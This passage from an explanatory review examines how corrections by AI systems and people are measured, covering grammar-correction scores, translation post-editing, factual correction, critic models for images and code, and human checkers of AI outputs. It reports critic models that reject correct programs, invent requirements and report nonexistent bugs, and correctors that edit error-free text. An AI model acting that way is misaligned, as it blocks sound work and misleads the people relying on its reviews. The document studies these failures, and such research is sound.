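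The over score is 4/8, also 50 percent, but it is a share of the system's eight edits, not of the six errors, so it can change even if the number of needless edits stays the same. If system A repaired all six errors correctly and still made four needless edits, its over score would fall to 4/10, or 40 percent.

Older methods report precision (the share of the system's edits that match the expert's) and recall (the share of the expert's corrections that the system reproduced). Wrong repairs and needless edits both lower precision, and ERRANT, a common scoring program, also counts each wrong repair as a missed error. Two systems can then get identical scores for different failures:

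| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right repairs | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong repairs | 1 | 3 |
| Missed errors | 2 | 0 |
| Needless edits | 4 | 2 |
| Precision | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| Hit | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong | 17% | 50% |
| Under | 33% | 0% |
| Over | 50% | 25% |

System B finds every error but botches half of the repairs. System A needs to find more errors and leave more correct text alone.

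Researchers still usually cite precision and recall as evidence that one kind of model overcorrects and another undercorrects. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) compared small models trained for grammar correction with general language models. On one standard test, the small model EditScorer had a precision of 67 percent and a recall of 36 percent, while GPT-3.5 had 37 percent and 51 percent. GPT-3.5's low precision could come from needless edits, wrong repairs, or good corrections that the expert hadn't chosen.

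Park and colleagues then told a later version of GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could. Its recall rose from 51.7 to 54.8 percent and its precision fell from 52.8 to 48.2. They also gave the overcorrected sentences to a small model trained to keep the good changes and undo the rest, which reached a precision of 62 percent and a recall of 45. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but overcorrection may still be due to the instruction as much as the model.

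### Why one reference is not enough

An expert might correct "These kind of errors is common" to "This kind of error is common," while a system corrects it to "These kinds of errors are common." The two corrections are equally good, but the system gets a hit score of zero because, compared word by word with the expert's version, it appears to have missed two errors ("These" and "errors") and made two needless edits ("kinds" and "are").

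If a second expert had written the same version as the system, that would solve the problem here, but the evaluator would then have to decide how to combine the two references. CLEME2.0 offers a strict method, which compares the whole sentence with one expert's version at a time, and a looser one, which lets each edit match any expert's version. The looser method can give credit to a mixture that no expert would accept, such as "This kind of errors are common", which takes one change from each expert and is still wrong.

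Ye and colleagues tested which way works better by comparing the rankings each gave to grammar correction systems with rankings by people. For a group of older systems, the looser matching raised the correlation (1 is perfect agreement) from 0.73 to 0.78, averaged over six sets of references. For newer systems it made almost no difference.

Adding reference corrections did not reliably help either. Ten people corrected the texts in BN-10GEC, far more than in the standard CoNLL-2014 set. With looser matching, CLEME2.0's scores agreed with human judgments slightly better on BN-10GEC, while ERRANT's agreed slightly worse. The sets also differ in other ways, so the number of references may not explain these results.

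A system's score also depends on how freely the experts edited. Some reference sets contain only minimal corrections, while in others the experts also rewrote sentences to make them more fluent. If a system leaves an awkward but grammatical sentence unchanged, this counts as correct under a minimal reference but as a missed error under a fluent one.

### Edit weights and human rankings

CLEME2.0 can also give some edits more weight than others. It applies one edit to the original sentence, measures how far this changes the sentence's similarity to the reference, and uses the size of the change as the weight. The learner's sentence with "diagonosed out" asked whether people with a genetic disease should "disclose this result to our relatives". The system made four edits:

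| Edit | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "diagonosed out" → "diagnosed out" | Wrong repair | 0.056 |
| "disease" → "diseases" | Right repair | 0.006 |
| "this result" → "the results" | Needless edit | 0.019 |
| "our" → "their" | Needless edit | 0.021 |

Without weights, the hit, wrong and over scores are all 50 percent. Weighting lowers the hit score to 10 percent and the over score to 39 percent, and raises the wrong score to 90 percent.

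These weights are hard to defend in this case. Changing "our relatives" to "their relatives" changes who is told about the disease, yet this edit gets barely more weight than the harmless edit "the results". The spelling repair presumably brought the sentence closer to the reference, but its large weight counts against the system because the method ignores whether an edit made the sentence better or worse.

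The weights help a little over many sentences. On SEEDA, a set of human rankings of newer systems, the average correlation was 0.58 for ERRANT, 0.92 for CLEME2.0 without weights and 0.94 with them. An older measure called GLEU reached 0.89 without separating the failures, so separating them is not the only way to agree with people.

To rank systems, CLEME2.0 has to combine the four scores into one. For a whole collection of texts, the formula is:

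total = 0.45 × hit + 0.35 × (1 − wrong) + 0.15 × (1 − under) + 0.05 × (1 − over)

System A scores 0.64 and system B scores 0.59. A system that changed nothing would score 0.40, if its over score counts as zero. Needless edits can lower a system's score by at most 0.05, so a company that worries about them should check the over score directly. Ye and colleagues found the four numbers by searching for the best settings, so some of the agreement with people may come from that tuning.

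Among the older systems, people tended to rank those with fewer wrong repairs lower, so a low wrong score is not a good sign on its own. Ye and colleagues suggest that this score favors systems that edit only when they are very confident. They also acknowledge that agreement on rankings doesn't establish that the four scores describe a system's weaknesses correctly, and they have not yet tested this with people.

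### How much a translation changed

Translators call correcting a machine translation "post-editing". The usual measure of it is the translation edit rate, which is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the text used for comparison. The rate between the base output and the corrected version measures how much the corrector changed. This is easy to confuse with the rate between either version and an expert's reference translation, which measures how far that version still is from the reference.

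For the contract that expires on 3 July, the rates look like this, with six words as the length throughout:

| Version | Change from base output | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|
| "The contract starts on 3 June" (base output) | 0% | 33% |
| "The contract expires on 3 June" | 17% | 17% |
| "The contract expires on 3 July" (reference) | 33% | 0% |
| "We wish to remind you that the agreement comes to an end on 3 July" | 200% | 183% |

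The wordy version is over five times as far from the reference as the original mistranslation, although it gives the right date and the original gets both the event and the month wrong.

The gain-to-edit ratio combines the amount of change with a separate measure of quality:

gain-to-edit ratio = improvement in quality / edit rate between the two versions

*Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (Farooq and Kanojia, 2026) used this ratio to study a small offline translator. When a translation looked doubtful, the system generated several alternatives and chose the one most similar to the others. The researchers measured quality with COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings, on 1,012 sentences translated from English into Spanish.

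With ten alternatives to choose from, the system changed 580 sentences. The median ratio was +0.0048, so the typical change helped slightly, but the mean was −0.0019. Farooq and Kanojia attribute the difference to a tail of large edits that gained little.

Small edits seem to have caused the negative mean ratio instead. Average quality over all the sentences rose by 0.0011, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Dividing by the edit rate magnifies the effect of small edits, so the mean ratio can be negative when the total gain is positive only if small edits did worse than large ones. Suppose one correction changes half the words and raises quality by 0.04, and another changes a twentieth of them and lowers it by 0.01. The total gain is 0.03, but the ratios are +0.08 and −0.20, and their mean is −0.06. An evaluator should therefore report the total gain and the total amount of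 change alongside any average of ratios.

Keeping more of the original doesn't guarantee a better correction either. In another version of the system, the second attempt favored translations that kept the main words of the first. Quality fell significantly. Farooq and Kanojia point out that those words came from translations that had just been flagged as doubtful.

### Deciding whether to edit a translation

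As machine translation improves, more sentences need no post-editing. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of about 207,000 marketing segments with corrections by professional linguists, separately measures how well a model chooses which segments to change. Recall is the share of the segments changed by the linguists that the model also changed. Precision is the share of the segments changed by the model that the linguists also changed. Neither measure considers what the change was, so a wrong repair counts as a success if the linguists also changed that segment.

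The study's models date from 2024, and the cautious ones did better. GPT-4o had high precision and lower recall, and it brought the translations closer to the linguists' versions in six of seven languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more of the segments that needed changing, but it also edited many good ones and moved the translations further from the linguists' versions in all seven languages. Part of this penalty may be unfair, because *LangMark* has only one reference per segment, so a good edit that differs from the linguist's lowers the score.

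References made by post-editors can also contain needless edits. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, used a language model to classify 200 corrections to literary translations from English into Sinhala, and it labelled 49.5 percent of them purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with one another fairly well. An editor who fixed every real error and nothing else would appear to have missed many necessary edits if measured against such a reference.

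A model trained on these corrections made the translations slightly worse, increasing their distance from the reference from 24.98 to 25.85 percent. In a sample of 200 sentences that all had human corrections, it copied the machine translation in 71.5 percent of cases. As Wijesiri and colleagues increased the penalty for departing from the machine translation, the results improved steadily until the model was only copying. On much poorer translations, a moderate penalty gave better results than either free editing or copying, so some of the model's edits there were useful. Wijesiri and colleagues think inconsistent optional changes in the training data caused the failure on literature, though they have not shown this directly.

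For human editors, the amount of editing is also a weak guide to the result. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professionals edit machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Some saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Other professionals then counted the major errors in 148 segments before and after editing:

| Version | Major errors, Italian | Major errors, Dutch |
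|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Highlights where earlier human editors had made changes | 6 | 32 |
| Highlights where the translation model was uncertain | 42 | 18 |
| Highlights from a trained error detector | 28 | 30 |

The Italian editors without highlights changed about 5 percent of the characters. Those who saw the uncertainty highlights changed 13 percent and left more than twice as many major errors. The Dutch editors who saw the same highlights left the fewest major errors in their language. Each figure is an average over only three editors, so differences between individuals could explain much of the pattern. Editing reduced the number of major errors in every group, but the totals don't show how many errors the editors fixed and how many they introduced.

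### Passages with nothing to correct

A test that contains only faulty passages can make a corrector that edits too much look well calibrated. Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, show this with about 925 paragraphs of Chinese professional writing on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They planted language errors in one group of paragraphs, factual errors in a second and both in a third, and left a fourth free of errors.

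They tested several ways of correcting the text. In the one-pass method, a model searched the web and then corrected language and facts together. The two-pass method corrected language first and facts afterwards. The agent wrote a to-do list before editing and could search again as it worked. These are some of the edit rates, in edits per 100 characters:

| Model and method | Paragraphs with both kinds of error | Error-free paragraphs |
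|---|---|---|
| Edits needed | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| GLM-4.7, one pass | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.7, agent | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, one pass | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, two passes | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agent | 0.78 | 0.39 |

GLM-4.7's one-pass method made exactly as many edits as the faulty paragraphs needed, but it also made 0.43 edits per 100 characters in the error-free ones, or about two per average-length paragraph. DeepSeek's one-pass method edited the error-free paragraphs more than the faulty ones. Kai and colleagues report that models' explanations for such changes often described the new wording as "more formal" or "more standard".

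Precision was also lower on text with fewer errors. GLM-4.7's one-pass method had a precision of 72 percent on paragraphs with both kinds of error, 64 percent on those with only language errors and 53 percent on those with only factual errors, which had the fewest errors of the three. Some of this difference is automatic, because the same number of needless edits makes up a larger share of all edits when there are fewer errors to fix.

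But the model also seems to have made more unneeded changes when it had less to correct. If 28 percent of its edits on the mixed paragraphs failed to match the reference, it made about 0.2 such edits per 100 characters there, compared with 0.43 on the error-free paragraphs. The GLM-4.7 agent's rates were nearly equal, at about 0.14 and 0.15.

The error-free paragraphs may contain a few real mistakes that the annotators missed, but probably not enough to explain these rates. When Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on two million characters of professional text, each product found an average of about 0.04 confirmed errors per 100 characters. The products miss many errors, but the true rate would have to be ten times higher to account for GLM-4.7's rate of 0.43.

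### What the wrong direction means for text

A correction can make a sentence worse by reversing its meaning, making a true statement false, or lowering its quality as judged by people or a scoring model. Reversed meanings are the clearest case, but they are hard to detect by counting changed words, since removing "not" is a single edit.

Professional editors often leave a reversed meaning in place. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in the machine translations, including wrong numbers and inverted statements. Editors without highlights changed 44 percent of them, and editors with highlights changed 60 to 63 percent. One planted error removed a negation, which turned a finding of no significant differences into a finding of significant differences. Three of six editors without highlights changed it, and in the three groups with highlights, two, two and three of six did. The experiment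 gives little evidence of how often editors reverse a meaning themselves.

Judged quality is easier to measure at scale, but whether a correction appears to raise or lower it can depend on the judge. In Wang and Wu (2026), *Diagnose, Then Repair*, one language model listed the errors in translations of online-shopping text and another repaired only those errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the repairs, the Italian translations gained 3.7 points on COMET, which uses a reference translation, and lost 1.7 on COMETKiwi, a related score that doesn't. For German, both scores rose.

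One possible explanation is that the first model received examples from the company's earlier translations. For German, the method gained only 0.2 COMET points without these examples and 3.5 with them. Many of the edits may therefore have replaced acceptable wording with the company's preferred wording, which a score computed without a reference translation cannot reflect.

A second round of repairs mostly lowered quality. Wang and Wu gave the corrected German translations to seven models, and the COMET score fell for five, stayed the same for one and rose by 0.14 for one. The largest fall, 1.86 points for GPT OSS 120B, is hard to believe. That model flagged only 5 percent of the segments for further editing, so if the score is an average over all segments, the flagged ones would have had to lose about 36 points each on average.

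### Correcting facts

A corrector can make a text more accurate by deleting whatever looks doubtful. Suppose a model writes a summary with ten claims, of which seven are true. One corrector replaces the three false claims with true ones. Another deletes the three false claims and three of the true ones. Both final texts are 100 percent accurate, but the second keeps only four of the seven original true claims. An evaluation of factual correction therefore needs two measures: the share of claims in the final text that are true, and the share of the originally true claims that survive.

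Kai and colleagues report how well factual edits matched the planted errors, but not how much true content survived. People also wrote the original paragraphs, so the results may not carry over to model-written text, where the errors can be of other kinds. These are the results, in percent, for the paragraphs with only factual errors:

| Model and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, no search | 24 | 38 |
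| GLM-4.7, one pass with search | 53 | 78 |
| Kimi-K2.5, no search | 18 | 31 |
| Kimi-K2.5, one pass with search | 56 | 68 |

Searching for evidence roughly doubled the number of errors that the models corrected, but almost half of their edits did not match the reference. Some of these edits were probably harmless rewording. An edit that replaces a correct date or amount makes a true statement false, but it lowers the precision score by the same amount as a harmless one.

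Search can lead a corrector to replace correct text with an error when a source is out of date. In one case, the agent checked a passage of government statistics and found two results that supported the text and one that contradicted it. It searched again, identified the outdated source and left the correct figure unchanged. A corrector that trusted the contradicting result would have introduced an error supported by a citation.

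Correcting the language can also make a factual error harder to spot. Kai and colleagues describe a medical note that contained a misspelled diagnosis of urethritis, although the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Models often fixed the spelling and kept the wrong diagnosis. The note had improved by a count of errors, but it had also lost the typo that might have made a doctor check the diagnosis.

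## Whether a critic model fails at finding, explaining or fixing the error

When a correction fails, a substitution test helps separate the critic's failures from the repairer's. The evaluator keeps the same faulty outputs and the same repairer, replaces the critic's diagnoses with correct ones, and counts the successful repairs again. The increase is the number of repairs lost because of the critic's diagnoses. The repairer failed to fix the remaining errors even with the right diagnosis.

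### Correct instructions for an image editor

Agarwal and colleagues ran this test on 2,212 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image generator. Object-detection software compared each image with its prompt, passed 888 images, failed 1,324, and listed what was wrong with each failure. If a prompt asked for four handbags and the software found two, for example, the researchers' program told the editor to add two more, leaving exactly four. The same editing model carried out these correct instructions and, separately, instructions from other sources:

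| Source of the instructions | Faulty images repaired (of 1,324) | Right images broken (of 888) |
|---|---|---|
| Critic model | 226 | 23 |
| One general instruction for every image | 246 | 63 |
| Critic trained on correct diagnoses | 420 | 18 |
| Correct diagnoses | 512 | 0 |

Correct diagnoses more than doubled the number of repairs, but 812 images stayed wrong. The zero in the last row is automatic, because the right instruction for an image that is already correct is to leave it alone.

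The general instruction contained no diagnosis. It quoted the prompt and asked the editor to make the image match it, or to leave the image unchanged if it was already correct. This still repaired slightly more images than using the critic did. The critic's advantage was that it left most correct images alone, editing only 65 of the 888, although it broke 23 of those. A substitution test should include a general instruction as a control, because 226 repairs would otherwise look like good evidence that the critic's diagnoses were useful.

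The critic named the right kind of error and the right object for 39 percent of the faulty images, or about 522. Most of its wrong diagnoses were on the 626 faulty images that it kept or referred instead of asking for an edit. When it asked for an edit, its diagnosis was right about three times in four.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained the same model on correct diagnoses for images from other prompts. The trained critic listed exactly the right edits for 71 percent of the faulty images, compared with 33 percent for the untrained model using the same output format. Its 420 repairs recovered most of what the original critic had lost.

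The editor often failed in basic ways. In 56 percent of the 812 unrepaired images, an object the editor should have added was still missing, and in 9.5 percent, the editor had broken something that was right before. Counting was the hardest task, with 38 of 201 failures repaired. In a sample of 58 counting failures, generating a new image from the same prompt fixed 15, while correct editing instructions fixed 13. Using a different editor raised the total number of repairs only from 512 to 522.

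### How far the test divides the blame

Many errors need both a better critic and a better editor, so the failures can't be divided cleanly into 286 caused by diagnosis (512 minus 226) and 812 caused by editing. Suppose a critic diagnoses 40 percent of errors correctly, and the editor fixes 40 percent of those and nothing else. Together they fix 16 percent. A perfect critic would raise this to 40 percent, which suggests that diagnosis accounts for 24 points of the failures and editing for the remaining 60. A perfect editor would also raise it to 40 percent, which suggests instead that editing accounts for 24 points and diagnosis for 60.

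The same overlap exists in the image experiment. The critic failed to give the right diagnosis for about 802 images, and correct instructions repaired only 512 images in all. So for at least 290 images, the critic was wrong and the editor would have failed even with correct instructions.

The correct instructions weren't always the best either. Of the critic's 226 repairs, 56 were on images that stayed wrong when the editor was given the correct instructions. Some of these repairs were probably luck, and others may have come from a different edit that was easier to carry out. The editor could therefore fix at least 56 of the 812 images that it seems unable to fix.

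The detection software, which supplied the diagnoses and scored the results, also makes mistakes. One person checked 40 repairs from each source without knowing the source, and confirmed 80 percent of those from the original critic, 60 percent of those from the trained critic and 70 percent of those from correct diagnoses. After adjusting for these rates and subtracting broken images, Agarwal and colleagues estimate 158 net corrections for the original critic, 234 for the trained one and 358 for correct diagnoses. The order is the same as before the adjustment, but training seems to have helped much less. The samples are small, so these estimates are rough.

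### Using the test on code and text

Planted bugs make the test possible for code, because the evaluator knows where each bug is and what it does. The difficulty is deciding how much to tell the repairer. In the earlier exam-score function, "students with exactly 50 are missing" leaves the repairer some work. "Replace `>` with `>=` and multiply by 100" leaves almost none, so nearly every repair would succeed and the test would attribute almost every failure to the critic. This is less of a problem with images, because an editor told to add two handbags still has to draw them.

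The correct diagnosis and the critic's should therefore contain the same kinds of detail. For example, both could give the faulty line and the symptom but leave out the new code. Agarwal and colleagues did this by using the same templates to write the correct instructions and the trained critic's instructions.

A language model that repairs code or text can also find errors itself, so it may fix an error despite a bad diagnosis. It may also reject a good diagnosis. The control without a diagnosis is therefore even more important here, because it shows what the repairer can fix alone.

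In text, a correct diagnosis may also allow more than one repair. An editor told that "the month is wrong" knows what to change, but there are many good ways to respond to "this sentence is awkward". The test therefore works best for planted factual errors and clear mistranslations, and worst for style.

### Are stronger models' errors harder to correct?

When one model reviews its own work, an evaluator has to separate the steps by asking about each one. Li did this for detection, localisation (finding the faulty step) and correction, using 500 school mathematics problems:

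| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |
| DeepSeek | 94% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |

The hint was the model's own guess about which step was wrong, so this was not a substitution test. A wrong guess could easily direct the model to the wrong step. Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without. That difference is too small to show that hints helped DeepSeek.

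DeepSeek was the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors and fewer arithmetic slips. The evidence is thin because DeepSeek made only 30 errors. If it had the same chance of correcting an error as the other two models combined (28 percent), it would still correct five or fewer of the 30 about one time in eight.

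The kinds of error don't fit the explanation well either. Only 37 percent of Claude's errors were calculation errors, compared with 62 percent of GPT-3.5's, so Claude should have corrected a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5, but it corrected a slightly larger share. The models also classified their own errors, and DeepSeek probably left some of its 30 errors unclassified, because its shares of 44, 33 and 22 percent are only possible with 9, 18 or 27 errors.

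The image experiment is a better test of the idea because the editor and the quality of the instructions stayed the same. With correct instructions, the editor repaired 39 percent of the failures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 32 percent of those from the much stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5. Most of this gap comes from the mix of failures. The stronger generator rarely left out an object, which is fairly easy to fix, and more of its failures were misplaced objects, which are hard to fix. If the editor had repaired each type of failure as often as it did for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it would have fixed about 34 percent of the stronger generator's failures. So a stronger system's remaining errors can be harder to correct, mainly because fewer of them are the easy kind.

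### The same error in the model's own answer

A model may also fail to correct an error that it is able to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same wrong answer in two places. In one condition it appeared in the user's message, and the model replied. In the other it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. These are the average shares of problems that ended with the right answer, for models that don't produce long reasoning before they answer:

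| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as:

blind spot = 1 − accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message

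A value of zero means that a model corrects an error equally often in a user's message and in its own reply. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models and 41 percent for the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected almost every trivial error in a user's message but only 43 percent of the same errors in its own reply.

Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui thinks the cause is the training data, because its example answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In support of this, training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, many with corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so the effect probably matters less for newer models of that kind.

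Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate who made the error from where it appears, so it doesn't show that models miss two thirds of their errors because the errors are their own. Where the error appears could matter because a model can stop after writing an answer, while a user's message calls for a reply. Review systems usually show the model its earlier answer in a new message and ask for a check, which is closer to the condition where models did well. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini caught more of the errors in its own solutions than an outside reviewer did.

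The effect was also much smaller for errors that the models had made themselves. When Tsui took wrong answers that small models had failed to correct and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may not have known how to fix the rest, or may have failed to use what they knew, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The 64.5 percent figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, which the models could usually correct when a user seemed to have made them.

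### Critics that reject correct code

Li measured detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored perfectly. Jin and Chen avoided this by giving models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks. In one prompt they asked only whether the code met the requirement, in another they also asked for an explanation, and in the last they asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

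These are the results for 164 short Python problems. Each cell gives the share of correct programs that the model rejected, then the share of faulty programs that it accepted:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2.4% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 2.4% | 34% / 1.2% | 36% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 8.5% | 23% / 7.3% | 34% / 5.5% |
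| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 6.7% | 31% / 14.6% | 49% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 17.1% | 87% / 6.7% | 84% / 6.1% |

When asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o rejected the four faulty programs it had accepted before, but also 77 additional correct ones. It had become more likely to reject programs but hardly better at telling correct ones from faulty ones. Every model in the table rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest.

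Jin and Chen think asking for explanations and fixes encourages models to look for faults. The layout of the longest prompt supports this. The model had to give its verdict first, so it hadn't yet written an explanation that could mislead it. It also had to write an explanation and new code only after a "no", which may have suggested that "no" was the expected answer. The experiment doesn't test these possibilities separately.

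Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Most were claims about what the program did, and complaints about style or speed were rare. In 48 percent, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. In 14 percent it invented a requirement, and in 13 percent it wrongly claimed that the code mishandled a boundary, such as by using `<` where `<=` was needed. GPT-4o sometimes gave an explanation that supported the program it had just rejected.

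A critic can also reject faulty code for the wrong reason. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty short program, its explanation matched the symptom 98 percent of the time but the type of bug only 59 percent. Matching the symptom is easy because most bugs produce wrong output. The bug-type scoring seems too strict. In one example, a loop that should have run until a number reached 0 stopped at 12. The model identified the faulty condition and explained what it should have been, which was enough for a programmer to fix the bug. Its answer still counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

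Changing the prompt can reduce false rejections. An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested a prompt that told the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code did, and then compare the two, without asking for a fix. GPT-4o's false rejections on the short Python problems fell from 48 to 15 percent. On another set of problems they fell only from 36 to 31 percent, and Gemini's rose slightly. The study used only correct programs, so it couldn't measure whether the prompt also made the models accept more faulty ones.

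The starting rates aren't very stable either. GPT-4o rejected 48 percent of the correct short programs in the 2025 study and 26 percent in the 2026 one, although both prompts asked only for a verdict.

### Testing the critic's objection

If a critic proposes a fix, an evaluator can run it instead of relying on the explanation. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this whenever a model rejects a program and supplies new code. It runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description:

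| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Accepts the original, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, since the fix would have broken it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Asks the model to judge again, up to twice, and keeps the rejection if that settles nothing |

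On the short Python problems, the filter cut GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 71 to 23 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 46 to 9 percent. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by less than two percentage points. On a set of 40 programs with thin test suites, four of the five models accepted one more faulty program with the filter than without it.

The filter needs tests, but programs that count as correct should already pass the benchmark's tests, so anyone with those tests could accept the programs without a critic. The results therefore don't show how well the filter would work with only the AI-written tests. Those tests may be wrong, which would explain why some false rejections remained.

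Statistical models allow a similar check without an answer key. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) had a language model criticise a statistical model of radon levels in houses. The statistical model wrongly ignored which floor each measurement came from. The critic turned each objection into a calculation on the data. The system repeated the calculation on data simulated from the statistical model and kept the objection only if the two results differed by more than chance would explain.

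Of 20 objections, five survived the test, which filtered out false ones. Four correctly pointed to the missing floor variable. The fifth correctly noted that the range of radon levels was off, but it didn't identify the cause and wasn't specific enough to guide a repair. A language model that tried to act on it added variables indiscriminately.

### Bugs caught and problems invented

The best-known early study of this trade-off is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then rated reviews of it. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more nonexistent problems than they did.

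Reviews that made more claims were more likely to include both a particular bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff by having CriticGPT write several reviews and choosing among them with a score that included a bonus for length. A larger bonus produced more complete reviews with more false claims. They didn't know which bonus size would be best for training other models, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each one.

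Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review did better than this trade-off would suggest. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented problems, partly because the contractors often deleted its comments.

The researchers asked contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries, so these bugs were unusually hard to find. The study also used natural bugs, but only ones that a person had already caught, so these were easier for people to find. Neither set shows how many of ChatGPT's ordinary errors the critic would find.

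The study reports that contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63 percent of the time on natural bugs. The paper's abstract describes this as a preference over human reviews, but OpenAI's summary describes it as a preference over ChatGPT's reviews. The figure is therefore poor evidence that CriticGPT beat people on these bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic objected to an answer, a second contractor read both the answer and the objection, and agreed 24 percent of the time that there was a serious problem. Without the critic, second contractors found a serious problem in only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The critic helped to find bad answers, but most of its objections didn't persuade the second contractor that there was a serious problem.

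OpenAI's later code reviewer can read the whole project and run code, while CriticGPT saw only a short program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Better information can improve both, while changing the length of a review mostly improves one and worsens the other.

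They deliberately let this reviewer miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this is positive:

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves a developer an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worthwhile if it has more than a 21 percent chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only four minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

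The best balance between false alarms and missed errors depends on who uses the criticism. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a critic that scores a model's code during training, because missing an error matters more there and no developer has to read every objection.

Developers made changes in response to 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 53 percent of its comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains useful on code from the same underlying model. But a developer may follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and the figures don't show whether the changes improved the code. They also leave out bugs the reviewer didn't mention.

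## How human reviewers correct AI outputs in experiments

People who review AI outputs can fail in the same ways as critic models. These failures are easier to count in an experiment than in a company, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. They often plant the errors themselves, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### Checking emissions figures

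In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, all 2,784 participants checked emissions values for the same ten tables. The researchers wrote these values by hand rather than generating them with AI, and imitated mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Participants first took a short tutorial, and every screen listed the rules for what counts as a correct value.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the scores. Four of them came with a wrong value and three with a right one. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong values that participants accepted, and the overcorrection rate measures rejections of right values. The scoring ignores what a participant typed in place of a rejected value, so it can't detect wrong repairs.

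How often people gave the right verdict depended heavily on what was wrong with the value:

| Value shown | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| Wrong under the rules for what counts | 31% |
| Right, but only under a technical distinction (BlackBerry's table) | 21% |

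Nearly four in five participants rejected the BlackBerry value, which was correct. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know that there are two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Lack of knowledge therefore seems to have led participants to reject a correct value as well as to miss errors.

That table may account for most of the false rejections. Suppose that BlackBerry's value was one of the three right values that counted, and that the four wrong ones were a misspelling, a wrong year, a wrong category and a broken rule. An overall accuracy of about 67 percent would then imply an average false rejection rate of about 33 percent for all three right values, but only about 10 percent for the two other than BlackBerry's.

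### Effort, early errors and bonus pay

Beck and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to type in a correction whenever they rejected a value. This group missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, and their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others.

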